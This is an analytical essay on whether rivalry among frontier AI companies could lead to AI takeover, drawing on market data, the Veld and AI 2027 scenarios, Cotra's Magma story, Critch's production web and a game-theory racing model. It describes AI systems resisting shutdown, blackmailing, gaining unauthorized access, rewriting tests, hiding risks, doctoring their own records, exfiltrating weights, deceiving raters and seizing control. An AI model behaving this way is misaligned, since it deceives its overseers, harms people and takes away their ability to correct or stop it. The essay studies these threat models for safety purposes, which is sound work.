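# Competition between AI companies as a cause of AI takeover

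## What a race between AI companies is and how it could end in takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the world's important decisions and people cannot take it back. Researchers who consider this possible disagree about what would cause it, and a contest between the United States and China is central to many accounts. Another explanation is competition among the handful of companies that build the strongest AI models. Each company earns money and raises capital by having a better model than the others, so each has a reason to start using a new model before it knows whether the model is safe. If this explanation is right, competition among companies could cause a takeover even if no government wanted to race.

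A single company with no rivals could build a dangerous AI system by mistake. People who call competition a cause of takeover argue that such a mistake is more likely, or harder to correct, when several companies are trying to get ahead of one another.

### The main terms

A frontier company builds AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Its models may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. For example, a coding model asked to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, explains that this can happen without anyone intending harm, because of how developers specify a goal or what the system picks up in training. In a larger example, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told prospective investors in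 October 2026 that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down (reported in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Takeover means that nobody can overrule AI systems or switch them off. For example, AI systems might run a country's power grid, banks and weapons, and keep running them after the government has ordered them to stop. People might survive this, but Grey and Segerie count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe, as they do extinction.

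Safety testing checks AI models, before or during use, for dangerous abilities, misaligned behaviour and weak safeguards. For example, testers may check whether a model can break into a computer network. These tests carry their own risks. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them found a password, used it to gain administrator access, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing anything beyond their assigned task.

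Companies also use their models themselves, often before the public can. This internal deployment is already routine at Anthropic, whose models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, according to a filing quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The interval between internal use and public release is harder to see from outside. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that AI spending per researcher climbed steeply in late July 2026, and guessed that staff had just received the model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI used the model internally for more than a month before releasing it.

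Premature deployment means putting a model to use before its developers have tested for its dangers and dealt with them. A company would be doing this if it gave a new model free access to its own code before checking whether the model plants hidden flaws there, even if no customer had ever used the model.

### How it differs from a race between states

In the company race, frontier AI companies compete to be first to build stronger models and win customers and investment. In the state race, governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, compete to lead in AI for the military and economic power it would bring. The main difference is who could order a stop. A company's managers or board can halt its own work, and a government can by law halt every company under its jurisdiction. No authority can order both the American and Chinese governments to stop, so they would have to agree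 to it, and each would have to trust or verify that the other was keeping its word.

In practice the two overlap. Some of the strongest companies are Chinese, so an American law would not stop the whole race between companies. Governments also intervene for reasons other than slowing the race. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a national security risk, and the two sides are still in court over it, as Nolan describes. The government was using its power over the company to loosen a limit the company had set for itself.

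### The companies as of December 2026

Until recently, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominated the market. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) says that Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok lack clout with customers. In early September, however, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines a set of benchmarks into one index of model quality, ranked Meta third and xAI, now part of SpaceX, fourth, followed by the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI, with Google seventh. Google has since released its Gemini 4 models.

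Leads among the top AI companies are small and do not last. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, Artificial Analysis put it nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's best model. By 9 September, it rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level with Fable's successor, at about 40% of the cost per task. Astra scored 6 points higher than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so a lead the size of Anthropic's in June amounts to roughly one release of progress. In November, Artificial Analysis placed OpenAI second with GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that delayed its next model by a few months for extra testing could expect to lose its position.

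Keeping up with rivals costs a great deal of money, most of it for computing power. A company rents or builds data centres, trains a model in them, sells access to it, and uses the growth in sales to persuade investors to pay for larger data centres. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Outside investment has grown just as fast. Fiegerman (2026) reported in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* that Anthropic had raised that sum privately at a valuation of $965 billion. The company then sold shares to the public in November. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, that sale raised $81 billion, more than the roughly $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Pejic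 puts the total at $107 billion, including a private placement made alongside the sale.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that sets the two companies side by side, found them nearly level in late November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of best model | 174 | 174 | Parekh |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion | Pejic |
| Commitments to buy computing power | $895 billion | $750 billion | Parekh |
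| Valuation | $1.5 trillion (share sale) | $1.25 trillion (latest private target) | Ortutay; Pejic |

The table slightly overstates OpenAI's present position. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before, and its quarter was running nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). It does not plan to list its shares until next year. Pejic doubts that it could list near its private valuation and therefore sees a contest between Anthropic and Google, while Parekh still sees one between Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has the advantage of paying for AI out of an existing business and owning its chips, cloud and channels to customers.

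Whether Anthropic makes money depends on the accounting. Ortutay calls it unprofitable under standard rules. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls it profitable because cash flow in the first half of the year was positive by $3.9 billion and the $80 billion "loss" came from revaluing notes as the company's own price rose. Mowshowitz's reading of the cash position seems better to me on the figures, but it does not settle much. The company had $131 billion on hand in October. Together with all of November's $107 billion, that would cover about a quarter of its computing commitments, $70 billion of which fall due within twelve months. The rest has to come from future sales.

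### Why a company might move early

Suppose a company has finished training a model, and its safety staff ask for three more months. Without rivals, the company would lose three months of extra sales by waiting, but with rivals it could also lose customers. Anthropic warned investors that its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, while some of its contracts for computing power require minimum payments regardless of demand. It also warned that missing an obligation could trigger defaults on other agreements. Its growth slowed to 45% over the three months of the third quarter, which the analyst Mowshowitz attributes largely to a period when its models compared less well with competitors'. If he is right, falling behind can reduce a company's revenue growth quickly.

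Investors add to the pressure, because the price at which a company can raise money depends on how its growth compares with expectations. Shares across the AI sector fell in October on a report that OpenAI's revenue was lower than people had believed (Wheatley, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, 2026). Pejic argues that in frontier AI cash often translates directly into model quality, so a company that raises less now tends to have a weaker model later. Anthropic has some protection from shareholders' demands. As a public benefit corporation, it must by law weigh their financial interests against its stated purpose of responsible AI development. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a structure in which the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote and a trust of financially disinterested members can elect most of the board. Shareholders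 therefore cannot easily order the company to hurry, though they can still decline to buy the next issue of shares.

Staff and reputation have a similar effect, though it is harder to measure. Researchers tend to want the strongest models and the most computing power, so a company that slips down the rankings risks losing the people who could help it recover. A top ranking also attracts customers who have no means of comparing models themselves. Reputation can also encourage caution. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has helped it win large companies as customers, since many of the steps that guard against catastrophe also make a model more reliable and easier to control. It is unclear how far this effect extends, because businesses pay for the reliability they can observe, and a model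 that behaves well for customers while hiding its aims would appear reliable to them.

A strong model speeds up work on its successor, so companies are also tempted to use it internally before they finish testing it. This temptation is probably the most important one for takeover. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, a trend that could end in a system able to design its own successor without help. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. Holding a finished model back for testing therefore slows work on the next one, even if the company has no plan to release the model.

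A company may also believe that it is more careful than the others. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a thread about *When AI builds itself*, argued that a developer should stop if it thinks catastrophe is nearly certain whoever wins, since stopping cannot make matters worse. If it thinks the danger is real but well short of certain, and that its own methods are better than its competitors', it can justify continuing, because stopping would give the lead to a more reckless competitor. However, every company can believe that its own methods are better, and they cannot all be right.

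When these pressures act on everyone, the result may be a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others do, though all would prefer that none did. For example, if two companies each test their models for six months, one might cut its testing to three months and win customers, and the other might then do the same and win them back. Neither has gained on the other, and both now release models with half the testing. A company that cares little about safety and would cut corners anyway is a different problem. Grey and Segerie list competitive pressure and corporate indifference as separate things that make AI risks worse. The remedies also differ. Companies caught in a race to the bottom should welcome a limit that binds every competitor at once, while an indifferent company would fight it.

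### Four claims

The argument that competition between AI companies could lead to AI takeover depends on four claims. Someone could accept some and reject others, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. **Rivalry makes companies spend less time or money on safety.** Of the four, this is the easiest to check against records: how long companies tested successive models, and what their policies and former staff say about competitors. Experiments with people playing rival developers can help, and so can the history of cars, aviation and banking. The trouble is that nobody can observe the same company without its rivals. A shorter testing period, such as several companies have adopted, might reflect pressure or better automated tests.

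2. **The lost safety work lets a dangerous misaligned model into use.** Incident reports and test results bear on this, but they have to show that the model was dangerous and also that the missing check would have caught it. Anthropic's four models that broke into real systems do not meet that standard, since by the company's account they were doing what testers had asked. A harder problem is that Anthropic also says its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result." If tests cannot find the fault, three more months of the same tests will not help much. Competition would then matter mainly through how little companies invest in better tests.

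3. **Such a model, or many of them, takes control.** This has never happened, so there is no record to consult. One possible route runs through internal deployment. Anthropic warned investors that misaligned models at work inside the company could undermine its safety research and introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models, so that a fault in one generation could pass to the next. Written scenarios such as *AI 2027* and war games can test whether a route like this hangs together and where it looks weakest. They cannot give its frequency. Measurements of what current models can do, and do unasked, show how much of the route is already open. Rival companies' models might conceivably hold each other in check, which is a reason to doubt that more competitors always means more danger.

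4. **No company can stop alone, and nobody stops them all.** Companies say the first half themselves. A joint statement on pacing, meaning a deliberate slowing of AI progress so that safety work can keep up, refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow"; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted it in full. In June, as Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. These statements come from interested parties, and "cannot" is doing a lot of work in them. A company can always stop. What it may be unable to do is stop without losing its position, and it may also doubt that its absence would slow anyone else. Mathematical models can show when that reasoning is sound. The second half of the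 claim depends on what governments and the companies jointly do, including under the White House accord of September 2026, and one common rule that every frontier company demonstrably obeyed would be enough to refute it.

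## Scenarios in which rivalry between companies leads to takeover

People often explore how a takeover could happen by writing a story with dates, companies and decisions. In most of these stories only one company matters. The main exception is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives the leading American company two close competitors. Steven Veld wrote it with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

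The story is a variation on the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), in which one American company is well ahead of the others. Veld's two large changes were to shrink the lead to a month and to make the dangerous model resist being shut down. He also assumed that alignment is slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. He kept the date of 2027 to make comparison easier, although the group thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive later.

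### Three companies a month apart

At the start of 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain is a month ahead of its American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is more than six months behind. DeepCent catches up partly because Chinese hackers steal the weights of an OpenBrain model, the file of numbers needed to run it.

| Company | Position in early 2027 | Share of computing power spent on safety, August 2027 | What happens to it |
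|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | One month ahead | 3% | The government sells most of its computing power to Elaris |
| Elaris Labs | One month behind | 7% | Absorbs NeuroMorph and builds the model the United States relies on |
| NeuroMorph | One month behind | 9%, up from 4% | Merges into Elaris |

OpenBrain lets its model reason in streams of numbers that people cannot read, which is more efficient than reasoning in text. NeuroMorph copies the method. Elaris tries it too, but finds it harder to catch the model cheating on its tasks and goes back to text, which slows its research.

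In May the companies' boards argue about whether to release their newest models. Some executives want more time to fix faults, and would rather use the computing power for research than for customers. Others reply that the first company to release will win the revenue and investors needed to pay for the next data centres. The second group prevails, and the companies release the models. These can do much of the work of programmers and other remote workers, so unemployment and profits both rise sharply.

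Then a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software on its drug-dispensing machines. The model removes a safety check that rarely triggers, because the software runs faster without it. The machines now give extra doses when they are busy, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find in the logs that the model had noticed the risk of overdose but had not told the engineers.

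This is a case of premature deployment, and competition plainly caused it. It is less clear that a few more months of testing would have prevented the overdoses. According to Veld, the model was optimising for speed, which had earned it the highest scores in training, and its training had never included the conditions that led to the overdoses. Testers would have had to think of those conditions themselves.

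NeuroMorph withdraws the model and more than doubles its spending on safety. Congress requires the companies to submit their strongest models for government testing and spends $1.5 billion on safety research. NeuroMorph's next model seems better behaved, though the company cannot rule out that the bad behaviour has only become harder to see. It uses the model internally anyway, because OpenBrain is pulling ahead. No harm follows, but this decision comes closer than any other in the story to the worry about company races, because managers override a specific doubt about a model on account of a competitor.

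In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better than any person at AI research and has goals that conflict with the company's. Some researchers grow suspicious and circulate a memo. Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's security, and it lets the next Chinese theft succeed. The stolen copy at the Chinese company DeepCent then makes a pact with DeepCent's own model, which is also misaligned. When a whistleblower leaks the memo, Elaris and NeuroMorph finish merging. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has doctored its own records, and the human experts find the results ambiguous. The President has Agent-4 shut down anyway.

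From this point the plot depends mainly on the race between the United States and China. American intelligence discovers that China has drawn ahead, and the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to move most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. This ends the race between the companies in early November, and the combined company now devotes a fifth of its computing power to safety. Meanwhile Agent-4 has put its own weights on the internet and offered its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen accept. Agent-4 and Deep-2, the improved Chinese model, gain some control of weapons systems in several countries, but they put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%.

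In December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States retaliates with restraint. The two misaligned systems, Deep-2 and Agent-4, offer Elara-3 a bargain in which they leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 holds 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Together they design another system, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and the private bargain, which only the highest levels of the American government know about.

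Whether this counts as a takeover is a matter of degree. People keep the Earth, and American leaders agree to the terms. But the leaders agree under threat, other governments misunderstand what they are signing, and a system that people cannot overrule ends up on most of the world's AI chips. Kokotajlo commented that the sequence felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", and that the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or the world might have gone to war. He took it seriously because similar things often happen in the role-playing exercises the group runs.

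In this scenario, rivalry between companies causes the early release, the deaths and the merger, but not Agent-4, which also appears in the earlier scenario, where OpenBrain has no close American rival and spends the same 3% on safety. Veld says he gave race dynamics little weight because OpenBrain's safety spending was already so low that competitive pressure could hardly reduce it.

### *AI 2027*, where the pressure comes from China

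In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it. When their public models catch up with OpenBrain's, in early 2026 and again in July 2027, OpenBrain releases a better one. But it can stay ahead without selling its strongest models, so it keeps them inside the company, and only a small group of staff and officials know what they can do. By the summer of 2027, the trailing companies are asking for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. They fail because the President supports OpenBrain.

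After the safety team reports that Agent-4 seems to be working against the company, a committee of company managers and government officials holds the decisive meeting on whether to keep using it. The safety team wants to go back to the previous model and build a more transparent successor, even if it is less able. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead.

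The scenario then has two endings. In one, the committee continues development, the government spreads the AI through the military and the civil service, and the AI uses the race with China to argue for being given even more to do. Once it has enough robots, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the government combines the leading American projects, brings in outside researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. The resulting AI obeys the committee, which becomes the most powerful group of people in the world. A summary on the AI 2027 website concludes that an international race will lead to cutting corners on safety. It adds that the decision-makers would lose a lot of power by slowing down, a motive that doesn't depend on a race.

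If the company two months behind had been American, the argument at the meeting would have been much the same, since a pause would still have given a competitor the lead. But the government could have ordered an American company to pause too, whereas it needed China's agreement to stop DeepCent. China had approached American diplomats about an arms-control treaty that summer, without success.

Events have been closer to Veld's starting point, since Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly level in late November. *AI 2027* gave its single leader $35 billion of revenue for all of 2026, while those two companies together took in $27 billion in the third quarter.

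### Whether more companies help or hurt

Veld's conclusion is more favourable to competition than his subject suggests. He thinks a close race among several companies has three main effects, and only the first is clearly bad.

**Less computing power for safety.** The standard worry is that companies that fear falling behind will put more of their computing power into making models stronger and less into making them safe. The numbers in the story do not illustrate this. The two trailing companies have the most reason to hurry, but they devote two to three times as large a share to safety as the leader does. NeuroMorph's high share follows a scandal, and Elaris cares about its reputation for reliability. Both motives are plausible, but the author chose them, and a different choice would have produced a darker story.

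A company that needs revenue has to sell its models, so the public sees earlier what they can do. In the story, the job losses and hospital deaths prepare people to react strongly when the memo leaks, and the government acts within weeks. A company without close rivals could keep its best models to itself, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Veld therefore thinks that earlier release probably lowers the risks of losing control of AI and of a few people gaining too much power through it.

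A reader who commented on the scenario doubted that anyone would care. The reader wrote that polls ranked AI as the least important issue and that hardly anyone in a survey of 2,400 people had heard of Anthropic. Four deaths in a hospital would make headlines for a day, in the reader's view, and a real shift in opinion might need around ten thousand. Those polls date from 2025, and public opinion has since shifted. In 2026 Bloomberg ran a headline about an "AI Future Alarming Voters". A more serious problem is that public alarm only helps if the first bad accident is small, visible and early, and a model that hides its aims until it can succeed would not cause one. Releasing models to the public also reveals little about what happens inside the companies. In Veld's story only 13% of the world's AI computing power serves customers, and NeuroMorph's most questionable decision concerns a model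 that the public never sees.

More companies at the frontier produce a wider variety of models. This makes it more likely that at least one company builds an aligned model, but also that at least one fails to. Suppose each company independently has a 30% chance of success. Going from one company to three raises the chance of at least one aligned model from 30% to 66%, and the chance of at least one misaligned model from 70% to 97%.

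The benefit depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If each company has only a 2% chance of aligning its model, three companies raise the chance of at least one aligned model to about 6%, which is still low. If each has a 95% chance, two extra companies add little to the chance of an aligned model and raise the chance of a misaligned one from 5% to 14%. More companies help most when alignment is moderately hard. Veld admits that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group. These figures also assume that each company's chance is independent, which is unlikely because companies copy one another's methods, as NeuroMorph does in the story, and may therefore all fail in the same way.

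It is also unclear whether an aligned model could stop a misaligned one. Veld sees two advantages for the aligned side. It does not have to maintain a false story, and people will support it once they know which model is which. Human support also lets Elara-3 use America's advantage in computing power to catch up with Agent-4 and Deep-2 and finally surpass them. But a misaligned system can use methods that an aligned one would refuse, such as arming criminals so that frightened governments ask for help, and it does not need anyone's permission. That could be enough for it to win where attacking is easier than defending, as may be the case with engineered viruses. Veld thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have won if they had had more time.

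Misaligned systems do not necessarily hold each other in check. Agent-4 and Deep-1 have different goals, and each would betray the other if it could take power alone, but neither can, so they cooperate. Rivalry does limit how long they can wait. Because Elara-3 is improving quickly, they force a confrontation with a one-in-ten chance of success, though they would have preferred to keep gathering strength. A misaligned AI with competitors may have to act early, which would give people a better chance of stopping it but would also lead to more takeover attempts.

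In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training AI on human feedback, agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding an AI system if there are fewer systems and more human work goes into each. This counts against having many developers, because three companies that each build their own model divide the available safety researchers among three models. In Veld's story this does not matter much, because Elaris uses NeuroMorph's published methods to make its own model safe. If the two companies had kept their safety research secret, having a variety of models would have been much less useful.

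### A takeover with only one company in it

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 scenario has no competing company. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text, images and human actions. It then practises a huge range of tasks, including mathematical puzzles, software and business advice, and gets a higher reward when people or automatic measures rate its work highly. Magma works hard on ordinary safety. If Alex lies or breaks a rule, the researchers penalise it and retest it until it passes every test they can think of.

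Cotra argues that this training does not teach Alex to be honest, because the people who judge it make predictable mistakes and deceiving them sometimes brings more reward than telling the truth. A capable model that understands how its training works will notice this. While Magma is in control, Alex's best strategy is to look safe and cheat only where doing so increases its reward. Later, Magma sets many copies of Alex to work on research in the outside world. The copies change things so fast that people no longer follow the details, and from then on Alex can get more reward by taking control of its own rewards than by pleasing people. If people catch an early attempt and punish it, Alex may learn to wait for a better opportunity.

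Cotra thinks takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold: training of this kind is enough to produce a model that can advance science by itself, Magma takes only basic precautions against takeover, and AI companies keep "racing forward". Racing forward means training the most powerful models they can without pausing before those models could defeat humanity.

The name of the third assumption suggests competition, but Cotra adopts it without arguing for it, to see what would follow. It could hold if Magma were simply ambitious, without any rivals. Explaining why a pause is unlikely, she suggests that somebody, "perhaps an authoritarian government", would be trying to build such systems, and that everyone would feel some pressure to get there first. Her only example of a competitor there is a government. She also notes that racing could make the second assumption come true, since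 hurried companies might have time only for basic precautions.

Cotra's scenario does not require rivals. If Magma were a monopoly, Alex would still learn the same lesson from the same rewards. Cotra also gives a reason why a monopoly might be careless. Ordinary safety work, which stops a model from insulting customers or deleting their files, is enough to make the model sell. A company could therefore sincerely believe that it puts safety first and never address the danger of takeover.

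Rivals would change how a company responds to a warning. According to Cotra, many safety researchers hope that companies will push ahead until their models become dangerous and then slow down. A monopoly could do that and lose little. If Magma had a competitor one month behind, it would face the argument that prevails in the boardrooms of Veld's story. Christiano said in his talk that each factor he listed makes things a little worse, but that some risk would remain if almost any one of them were removed. Cotra's story suggests that competition is such a factor for takeover by a single model.

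### When competition hands over the decisions

Other writers describe a loss of control in which competition is essential and no particular company or model is to blame. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a process agent-agnostic if it keeps going regardless of who carries out each step. He compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others carry on and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

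His main example is the "production web", which develops in these steps:

1. Several technology companies sell software that advises managers on how to run their businesses more profitably. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff.
2. Companies that do not automate their decisions fall behind those that do, so nearly all of them automate.
3. The most automated companies make deals faster than people can, and start to trade mainly with one another. Companies in mining, construction, property and robotics can soon supply each other with everything they need.
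4. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the record of payments that had told them what the companies were doing.
5. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone has suffered harm. Even the boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people.
6. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to switch them off. The companies gradually use up land, water and air that people need and machines do not.

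Critch's other versions of the story end the same way. In a second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, the banks automate as well, and governments do demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract business and the strict ones have to follow or decline. He argues that aligning or shutting down one company would achieve little, because another would take its place. He would also reduce the competitive pressure itself.

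The competitors in this scenario are mostly customers of the AI companies, such as builders, miners and banks. A race between frontier companies would make the software better and cheaper, but even if they all stopped improving it, a construction firm would still lose contracts to a rival that used the existing version more freely. Once the software was good enough, a limit on frontier models would not by itself stop the process.

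Two years earlier, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described something similar. It presents a slow failure and a sudden one, and rejects the picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In the slow version, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. For example, a company can measure complaints more easily than whether it treats people well, and an AI told to reduce complaints might make it harder to complain. In the sudden version, training, like a competitive economy, produces patterns of behaviour that seek to expand their own influence, and these patterns eventually dominate the system.

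Delegating work to AI on a very large scale would be very hard to undo. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined handing work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. Nobody would have another way to get the work done, and the system would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to go back. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AIs, would also oppose going back.

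Critics of the production web, including Christiano, asked why a company whose AI did what its owners wanted would stop serving them. They argued that an aligned automated chief executive would tell the board what was happening. If air or farmland ran short, it would protect them as energetically as it protected the electricity supply. Keeping people alive would take only a small share of a rich automated economy's resources, so a company that did it would hardly fall behind. On this view, the main problem in the story is misaligned AI, and competition is secondary. Critch's text gives the critics some support, because it describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks tuned for productive business practices.

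Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that competition reduces it. He imagines a board that meets its automated chief executive regularly to check that the company is still doing what it should. The meetings slow the company down and its rivals have stopped holding them, so the board stops too. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all the companies kept holding the meetings. The small losses compound, so if each decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted, a million decisions in a row would preserve almost nothing.

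That arithmetic assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, and on this point the critics still have the stronger argument. An AI able to run a company should also be able to notice the drift and negotiate with other companies' AIs to bring the meetings back. Critch thinks such bargains will be difficult without new research, and points out that antitrust law limits what companies may agree among themselves. His reply explains how boards could give up control while their AI systems obeyed every instruction, but it is much less convincing on how everyone then dies. If boards do give up control, that is enough for a takeover, provided Christiano is right that the delegation cannot be reversed.

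Unlike Magma's story, this one needs rivals. A monopoly could keep its meetings, lose a little speed and nothing else.

### What a written scenario can establish

Writing a story in detail exposes assumptions that a general argument can hide. Kokotajlo said that before reading Veld's draft he had not carefully considered what two misaligned AIs would do if one stole, or received, a copy of the other. He also admitted a flaw in *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people shut it down. Veld tried two other endings and ran into problems with both. He also found that the treaty in his story works only because people had already invested in technology for checking what data centres are doing.

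A forecast that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 correctly anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, but *AI 2027* was wrong about how far ahead one company would be in 2026. *AI 2027* predicted that it would be less accurate after that year. It estimated that AI progress in 2027 could be up to five times faster or slower than it described, and compared guessing the strategy of a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

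These scenarios don't establish how likely a takeover is. A long scenario is less likely than any single part of it. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. But there may also be many other routes to a takeover that a single scenario leaves out. Writers also choose some events for convenience. Veld thought the AIs' bargain might well have collapsed into war, but he let it hold largely because that outcome was easier to work out. The similarity between his ending and one in *AI 2027* is also weak evidence, because he borrowed Consensus-1 from it and worked with the same people.

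One reader suggested writing separate versions of Veld with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta in the lead, since each has behaved differently. This would be the most useful next step for studying the effect of company rivalry. In Veld, the leader happens to be the company that spends least on safety, and the more careful companies are a month behind. If the order were reversed, the leader might find the fault in its own model and have to decide whether to stop, knowing that a less careful company would catch up within a month.

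## Mathematical models of companies racing and holding back

A company that finds a fault in its newest model while a rival is one month behind has to weigh the danger of continuing against the disadvantage of losing its lead. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such choices. A theorist writes down what each side gains from every outcome and looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side would gain by changing only its own. Such mathematical models can show whether companies that know the danger, and would suffer from it themselves, would race anyway, but they can't show how dangerous AI is, because the theorist has to assume a level of danger at the start.

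### A lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as it should. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which would ruin every team equally.

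A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity". An enmity of 0 means the team does not mind who wins, and 1 means a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity would mostly reflect how much of the market the winner takes.

If every team knows every other team's ability, the leader has to find the highest safety level at which the second-place team will not try to overtake it.

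1. The leader chooses a safety level s. The scores are level when the second team's safety equals s − lead, so the second team has to go just below that to win.
2. If it does, it can expect almost exactly s − lead, its chance of avoiding a disaster.
3. If it stays behind, the leader wins with safety s, and the second team can expect (1 − enmity) × s.
4. Overtaking therefore pays only if s − lead is more than s − enmity × s, which is the same as s being more than lead ÷ enmity.

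So the leader chooses lead ÷ enmity, or 1 if that comes to more than 1. With enmity at 0.5, three different leads give these results:

| Leader's lead | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.1 and sets its safety at 0.2. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, but it would gain nothing, because it already expects half of 0.2, or 0.1, from losing. If the leader raised its safety to 0.4, the second team could win with a safety level of just under 0.3, and would prefer that to the 0.2 it expects from losing. So the leader stays at 0.2 and accepts an 80% risk of ruining everyone, itself included, because the second team could otherwise overtake it, though it never does. An 80% risk is the best case. If the second team has already cut its safety below 0.1,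 the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead, and neither gains by raising its safety alone.

The top team's average lead shrinks as more teams compete. If n teams have abilities that fall at random between 0 and 1, they divide that range into n + 1 pieces, each with an average length of 1/(n + 1). The lead is the piece between the top two teams, so it averages a third with two teams, a quarter with three and a sixth with five. The probability formula that Armstrong and colleagues use for the lead, n(1 − lead)^(n − 1), has the same average.

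The average risk is slightly higher than the risk at the average lead, because a lead beyond 0.5 adds no safety. With enmity at 0.5, their formula gives an average risk of 42% for two teams, 53% for three and 67% for five. Raising enmity to 1 takes the risk for three teams to 75%. If enmity stayed at 0.5 but abilities ranged from 0 to 2, skipping safety would close less of the gap between teams, and the risk for three teams would be 32%. Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity and persuade teams to merge, but can do little about how much skipping safety helps a team, because that depends on the technology.

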